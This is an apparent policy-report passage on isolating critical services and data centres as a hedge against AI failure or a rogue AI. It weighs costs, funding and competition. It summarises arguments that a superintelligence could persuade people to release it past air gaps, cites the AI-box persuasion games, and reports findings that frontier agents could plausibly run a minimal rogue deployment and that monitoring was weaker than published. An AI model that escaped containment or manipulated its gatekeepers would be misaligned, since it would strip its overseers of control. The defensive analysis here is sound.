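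Another objection is the time needed to protect thousands of water systems, hospitals, power plants and weapons sites, and to recheck them as AI improved. South Korea's backups for a single burnt data centre will take until 2028. Governments would also have to pay for much of this work before most people were convinced of the danger. But stronger infrastructure would also help against criminals and hostile states, and it would not rely on every AI developer being careful.

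*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues that defenders also face a mathematical limit, because no general method can guarantee that a superintelligence will do no harm. Suppose a checking program could always tell whether another program would harm people. Someone could give it a program that runs a calculation and does harm only if the calculation finishes. The checker's answer would then reveal whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question in every case, so a perfect checker is impossible.

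The same limit applies to phone apps, which people use safely without such a guarantee. The 2016 paper acknowledges this but expresses doubt that people could be equally confident about a superintelligence. The proof matters less for isolation, which restricts what a program can reach without requiring anyone to predict everything it would do.

### Why distance might not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter or contain one "a dicey affair".

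In their view, keeping such an AI inside a computer would not confine its influence, because people act on computer output and some would work for the AI, knowingly or not. With their help, it could acquire money, equipment and laboratories, and then develop technologies its opponents had not foreseen. A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win but not how. So if a defender can't think of a way past an air gap, that is weak evidence that none exists.

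This argument applies to distance as well as disconnection. The utility's air gap would not stop a contractor who came to service the equipment, and a remote data centre would still need fuel and spare parts. Isolation might therefore delay a superintelligence without stopping it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world should not build one and call for an international halt to development.

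The appeal to unforeseen methods is hard to test, since someone could make it against any defence. The chess comparison also assumes that both players start with equal pieces. A beginner with enough extra pieces can beat a grandmaster, and people now control nearly all the world's factories, power stations and weapons. How much that advantage matters depends on three assumptions.

The first is the speed of progress. Engineers can find and repair weaknesses if AI improves gradually, but most of that work would come too late if AI becomes far more capable within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July. AI that automates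 AI research could leave less time to strengthen infrastructure.

The two sides also disagree about how easily an AI could get human help. In five games in the 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI that tried, through text alone, to persuade a volunteer to release it, and he won three. This shows that some people will give in even to another human, but five private games with little at stake are almost no evidence of how often trained staff would. Each game also had only one gatekeeper, so the games did not test a rule that requires several people to agree.

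An AI may depend on human industry. Data centres need technicians, power stations and chip factories, so an AI that disabled the people who run them would eventually stop working. While that dependence lasts, it would have a reason to keep much of the economy going, and isolated communities might have years to organise. If robots could do all the work, the AI could outlast any store of fuel or food, including those in remote refuges.

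*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies losses of control by how much harm they cause and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" one is permanent, as with human extinction. Isolation is probably most valuable in bounded cases, where extra time and working services could make containment possible. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with strict cases, so they could be right about a superintelligence even if separate backups worked well against a weaker hostile AI.

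### How much present safety rests on limited capability

Anthropic's argument that its models pose little danger begins with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities to do harm undetected. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or to training that shapes the models' behaviour.

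They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that a model might still have harmful aims. They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The review also covers only one developer, whereas METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from earlier in the year, assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, the agents could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment, in which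 they run without permission, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

If limited capability is the main protection, it could weaken with each new generation of models. Even if no AI had yet attacked the utility's backup, that might only be because none had been able to. The utility would need to separate the backup before models became capable enough to interfere with it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

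Some precautions do not depend on a threshold. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the tools and permissions its task requires. The utility's forecasting model needs weather and demand data, but it does not need to operate breakers, change alarm settings or connect to the backup control room. Removing that access would make sabotage harder even if nobody could tell whether the model was hostile. The model could still do harm through its forecasts, so the utility would need to check them.

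### Could people live through a deliberate network shutdown?

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider shutting down the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined this and other last resorts and concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable and could cause enormous collateral damage. A shutdown without preparation would do massive harm to the economy and significant harm to people's well-being. How much harm would depend on which services stopped and for how long.

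Isolated services should reduce that harm. A water company that could run for three months without outside networks would keep supplying its customers, and hospitals whose staff could work on paper would keep treating patients. But some services would stop working much sooner. Sweden's offline card payments, for example, are meant to cover network failures of up to seven days. After that, people without cash could have trouble buying food even if they still had power and water.

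A seven-day internet shutdown might not be long enough. According to Vermeer, a shutdown could slow a rogue AI or stop it from spreading, but people would still have to remove it from the computers it had reached and coordinate that work without the internet. Maersk alone needed ten days to reinstall its computers after NotPetya, and its staff coordinated over WhatsApp, which would not work during a shutdown.

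As with Maharaj's human backups, better preparation would make officials more willing to disconnect before the evidence was certain. It could also tempt them to shut down networks on weak evidence, and a false alarm would do some harm even in a well-prepared country.

Smaller shutdowns look more practical. Vermeer suggests that planning could allow coordinated local, regional and national responses, with less collateral damage than one country's attempt to act worldwide. A government could start by disconnecting one town's public services for a day, with telephones and emergency staff available, and recording which services failed first.

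## What isolation costs and who would pay

A town can disconnect its public services from outside networks for a day at little more than the cost of staff time. Preparing to run them that way for months is much more expensive, because the town has to buy equipment, maintain it and keep people trained to use it, perhaps for decades before an emergency comes.

### Prices of the main measures

Public prices are easy to find for only a few kinds of isolation. Norway spent about €8.3 million building the Svalbard seed vault and later about €20 million upgrading it, according to NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Giraldez, Flores-Espino and colleagues collected the costs of 80 American microgrids in *Phase I Microgrid Cost Study* (2018). Microgrid Knowledge's *DER Developers Choosing Multi-Asset Microgrids, Often Off-Grid* (2026) gives a newer average cost from Xendee, a microgrid software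 company. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, which stockpiles essentials such as fuel and grain, gives the Finnish figures in *Funding*.

| Measure | Cost to build | Yearly cost | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svalbard seed vault | About €8.3 million, plus about €20 million for the upgrade | About €1 million | Opened 2008, upgraded from 2018; NordGen |
| Microgrid, per megawatt | $2.1–4.1 million on average, depending on the type of owner | Not found | 2018; Giraldez and colleagues |
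| Microgrid, per megawatt (vendor's figure) | $3.62 million on average | Not found | 2026; Microgrid Knowledge |
| Finland's emergency supply agency | Fund of about €2 billion, mostly stockpiles | About €25 million for administration, plus €66 million from a levy | 2026; National Emergency Supply Agency |
| US continuity programmes | Not found | Not found | – |
| Separating a utility's control network | Not found | Not found | – |
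| Air-gapped data centre | Not found | Not found | – |

The last two gaps are the most serious, because air gaps and compute islands are among the main proposed hedges against AI failures. The price of separating a control network also varies widely. A utility with its own fibre-optic cables and a few large sites would pay far less than one with hundreds of substations and rented lines.

The Svalbard vault shows how far a construction budget can understate the full cost. In February 2018, ten years after the vault opened, the government asked for the first 100 million kroner for an upgrade, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *The government proposes to allocate 100 million NOK to upgrade the Svalbard* (2018). The whole upgrade cost more than twice as much as the original construction. With running costs of €1 million a year, the vault would cost about €48 million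 over 20 years, only a sixth of it for the original construction. That total is still low, partly because the vault has no permanent staff on site and the gene banks do most of the work.

Campus microgrids cost an average of $3.3 million per megawatt, and conventional generators account for 76% of that. Microgrid controllers average about $155,000 per megawatt across all types of microgrid. A hospital that already owns suitable generators might therefore be able to disconnect from the grid for much less than the full price, though it would still need a controller, switchgear and engineering work. For a data centre that draws 100 megawatts and has no generation of its own, a microgrid would cost about $330 million if the campus average applied at that scale.

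### Staff can cost more than equipment

A rough estimate can fill part of the gap for data centres. Suppose a small compute island draws 100 kilowatts and has seven AI servers and a spare, at $300,000 each. Its power system costs $400,000 and three months of diesel costs $65,000. The equipment and fuel then cost about $2.9 million, excluding the building, cooling and security. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes five people, who cost $750,000 a year at $150,000 each, so within four years the utility would have spent more on staff than on equipment.

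Almost all of the cost of a non-AI fallback recurs every year, and it is much lower when the staff have other useful work to do. If ten of the utility's engineers each spend 12 days a year practising without AI, and a day costs $800, the drills cost $96,000 a year. But if AI has made five of those engineers unnecessary and the utility keeps them only for emergencies, their salaries add $750,000 a year.

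The cost of lost efficiency is harder to estimate. Jackson wants infrastructure operators to preserve manual or older ways of working, but accepts that these may be less efficient and that keeping them alongside AI has real costs. An isolated utility also gives up the savings from remote maintenance and cloud services, and this loss doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

### How much would be worth spending?

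The most a society should pay each year for a hedge, if it cares only about average losses, is

yearly chance of the disaster × loss × share of the loss the hedge prevents

As an illustration, suppose a correlated AI failure has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, and that a programme of isolation would cut the loss by 5%. The programme is then worth 0.005 × $500 billion × 0.05, or $125 million a year. Changing one input at a time gives:

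| Input changed | Worth spending each year |
|---|---|
| None | $125 million |
| Yearly chance of 0.1% | $25 million |
| Yearly chance of 2% | $500 million |
| Loss of $50 billion | $12.5 million |
| Loss of $5 trillion | $1.25 billion |
| Loss cut by 1% | $25 million |
| Loss cut by 20% | $500 million |

The answer ranges from $500,000 a year, with all three inputs at their low values, to $20 billion a year, with all three at their high values. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to rule out most of that range, so the calculation can't be used to set a national budget. It is more useful for testing a particular proposal, because it shows what someone would have to believe for the price to make sense.

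The imagined $500 billion loss is far larger than the loss from any recorded outage. Jackson cites estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty update cost about $13 billion worldwide, so the imagined failure would cost almost 40 times as much. But smaller failures can also justify spending. If one the size of CrowdStrike's happened every ten years on average, a programme that cut its cost by 5% would save an average of $65 million a year.

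The 5% cut in the loss is the share of the loss the hedge covers multiplied by how often the hedge works. For example, a hedge might work half the time and protect services that account for 10% of the loss. If the failure is a silent defect and the hedge works in only 16% of cases, the cut falls to 1.6% and the programme is worth $40 million.

A government that borrowed at 5% interest over 20 years could finance about $1.56 billion of construction with the $125 million a year. At $3.3 million per megawatt, that would buy about 470 megawatts of microgrids, enough for fewer than five large data centres, with nothing left for fuel or staff. The government would therefore have to choose a few vital services to isolate.

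The formula treats a 1-in-200 chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2.5 billion. Most governments would probably pay extra to avoid the larger loss, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. The formula is least helpful for a hostile AI, where the loss could be enormous and the hedge might prevent almost none of it, because multiplying a huge guess by a tiny one gives an unreliable estimate.

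### Why firms spend too little

A company has less reason to pay than society does, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a fallback costs a utility $1 million a year and saves an average of $300,000 for the utility and $2 million for its customers. The fallback is worth having, but the utility loses $700,000 a year by keeping it. A regulated monopoly may be able to pass the cost on to its customers, but a bank that did so might lose customers to a cheaper rival.

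In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of competition to push people out of more and more work. They argue that companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Part of the pressure comes from the higher cost of employing people. Experts take years to train and cannot be copied, and employing them involves taxes and labour rules that don't apply to AI. To a manager choosing a backup, a second copy of the model will therefore look cheaper than a trained person, even though it would have the same defects as the first.

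They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop developing a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A utility might stop training forecasters several years before the AI is good enough to replace them, and then have little choice but to use it.

Competition can lead a company to drop a fallback even when it saves more than it costs. Suppose two banks each have a 5% yearly chance of an AI failure that would cost an unprepared bank $300 million. A fallback that costs $10 million a year and prevents the whole loss would avoid an average of $15 million in losses a year. But a bank that drops it has a 77% chance of going five years without a failure, saving $50 million that it can use to cut prices. The bank that keeps its fallback may lose its customers, or drop the fallback too, before a failure shows that it was worth the money.

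Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives suggests that the process had not gone far by early 2026. Kulveit and colleagues' main concern is also broader than backups, and a few trained forecasters at each utility would not resolve it. They fear that people will permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and governments once those no longer need human work, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

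Jackson adds a weakest-link problem that infrastructure scholars noticed after the attacks of September 2001. A company may decide not to protect itself because a failure at an unprotected supplier would disable it anyway. If a utility can operate in an emergency only when five suppliers are also prepared, and each has a 50% chance of being prepared, the utility's own preparations help in about 3% of cases. The usual remedy after 2001 was for companies to prepare together in coalitions, though Jackson thinks regional or national governments could also take the lead.

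### Could resilience be a competitive advantage?

Jackson argues that countries and companies have a selfish reason to pay. The benefits of advanced AI will arrive over many years, and so will the harms from accidents, misuse and disruption. The country or company that keeps the largest net benefit will win in the long run, and it may not be the first to get the technology. Jackson draws on the researcher Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to develop AI and a marathon to use it.

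Jackson describes four futures. AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the damage it causes increases from one to the next. In the first, accidents are mostly small and local. In the second, they are frequent or large enough to cancel out most of the benefits. In the third, a "wildfire", damage spreads between companies and countries and slightly exceeds the benefits. In the fourth, a "firestorm", the damage is far greater than the benefits but stops short of global destruction.

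In Jackson's example, a runner-up gets the same technology later but has 5% lower accident costs. The table adds invented numbers to show when the lower accident costs would make up for the delay. In the table, AI brings each side benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts five years late.

| Future | Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net | Runner-up's yearly net | When the runner-up's total is higher |
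|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 16 years |
| Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |
| Significant net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start, but both lose heavily |

A small advantage in resilience therefore matters a great deal if AI's costs are close to its benefits, but hardly at all if the costs are low. Jackson recognises that resilience is less critical in the milder futures, but sees it as a hedge against not knowing which future will come. In the worst future, a 5% advantage would be far too small, and Jackson says companies and countries that cannot shield themselves might not survive.

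The example leaves out what resilience costs. In the second future, lower accident costs save the runner-up 4.5 a year. If the fallbacks and drills cost that much, it never catches up. The example also assumes that costs stay constant and that the leader's accidents don't harm the runner-up before it catches up. Jackson notes that if they did, the runner-up would have to make up those losses first.

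Both Jackson and Kulveit et al. could be right, because resilience may bring an advantage over 16 years even if competition drives the companies that paid for it out of business within five. The argument for an advantage is stronger for a country, because it benefits when one of its banks keeps another's customers supplied with cash, and it is less likely than a company to be eliminated by competition. Even so, Jackson finds that the main AI strategies of the United States, China and the European Commission discuss managing risk but do not present it as a source of competitive advantage.

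### Side effects

People who can afford a private bunker or a self-sufficient island home may feel less need to support measures that protect everyone. If they also have the most influence over AI policy, their shelters could make a disaster more likely. This is a good reason not to subsidise private shelters, but a much weaker reason not to subsidise shared services. A water company that can run offline protects its rich and poor customers alike, and nobody can use it to escape the consequences of a bad policy.

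Managers may also take more risks once they have a backup. If a backup halves the damage from each failure of the forecasting model, but the utility responds by letting the model control twice as much equipment, customers may be no safer. A regulator could limit this by approving more AI control only after staff show in an unannounced drill that they can take over the additional work.

More independent data centres could make AI harder to oversee. A developer or cloud company can sometimes spot misuse of a model on its own servers but cannot see what an air-gapped site does with a downloaded copy. An island with 56 chips is too small to train a leading model, though it could run one. However, Jackson notes that the design of large shared data centres makes it difficult to tell which customer's AI is misbehaving, so operators may have to shut down everything to stop one system. A small site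 with one owner and one task should be easier to inspect.

Governments could make registration and inspection a condition of any subsidy. If two inspectors spent two days a year at each of 1,000 sites, the work would require about 20 full-time inspectors. Inspections wouldn't reveal unregistered sites, but those could exist even without an isolation programme. Jackson also recommends that local emergency managers check in advance whether they have the legal authority to cut off a data centre's power or network, and learn where companies in their area are using AI.

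The most serious objection is that money for isolation could instead be spent on preventing the failure. In the illustrative calculation, cutting the loss by 5% is worth the same as cutting the yearly chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.475%. If spending $125 million on testing AI models would reduce the chance by more than that, the money is better spent on prevention. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which use of the money is better.

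Jackson replies that prevention alone is not enough, because some AI accidents are inevitable. Many resilience measures also help against storms and ordinary criminals, so their value depends less on one kind of disaster. Much of the money for resilience also comes from different sources than the money for prevention. A water company can't repair a flaw in a developer's model, but it can keep valves that people can turn by hand. Better prevention does make a hedge less valuable, though. If better testing halved the chance of failure, the isolation programme would be worth $62.5 million a year instead of $125 million.

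### Who pays now

Finland has the clearest funding arrangement, a levy mainly on electricity use. The National Emergency Supply Agency expects it to raise about €92 million in 2027 under a new law, or roughly €16 per resident. The levy funds many kinds of preparedness, including cybersecurity, so only a small part would relate to AI.

Finnish Energy (2026), the energy industry's association, opposed the increase because it fell entirely on electricity users, who would pay about €66 million a year instead of €10 million. Industry would pay almost half of the increase. At the proposed rate of 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour, a factory that uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year would pay €85,000 a year, and a data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would pay about €745,000. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) took no side on who should pay, calling it a political decision, but said that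 since Russia's invasion of Ukraine it had repeatedly run deficits to improve preparedness.

Dedicated funding can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that inflation had almost halved the real value of the levy's revenue since the early 2000s, and that the levy no longer covered stockpiling costs. Some government agencies had failed to budget for critical functions, so the emergency fund had paid for them, including salaries at the national cyber security centre. The government had set preparedness goals without saying what they would cost or which to drop if money ran short.

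The U.S. Department of Energy's *Microgrid Overview* (2024) lists microgrid parts that federal grid resilience grants can pay for, but also advises communities to consider cheaper options, such as strengthening power lines and protecting generators from the weather. *New DOE Funding Opportunity To Strengthen Microgrids in Remote and Industrial Regions* (Young, 2026) announced another round of federal support in May. Other federal incentives have disappeared, and two-thirds of developers in a survey covered by Microgrid Knowledge said state grants were not enough to make up for them.

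Data centre companies may pay for their own power supply anyway, to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power systems, reported that a third of data centres are expected to be fully off-grid by 2030. That would take some demand off the grid, but a data centre with one gas pipeline and no grid connection depends on the pipeline instead.

CISA asks operators to prepare for months of isolation, but Crowell & Moring describe no funding for the work, so the cost falls on the operators and their customers. Continuity of government relies on yearly budgets, so a budget dispute could disrupt FEMA, which helps the rest of the government keep working. Phillips (2026) told a congressional committee on FEMA's behalf that a lapse in funding would put many of the agency's employees on leave and could weaken its readiness for major incidents.

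Even Finland does not know the full cost of its preparedness, because companies there pay for a large part of it through their ordinary continuity planning. The National Audit Office found that nobody knows how much this adds to their costs, and was sure only that the €2 billion emergency fund could not cover it.
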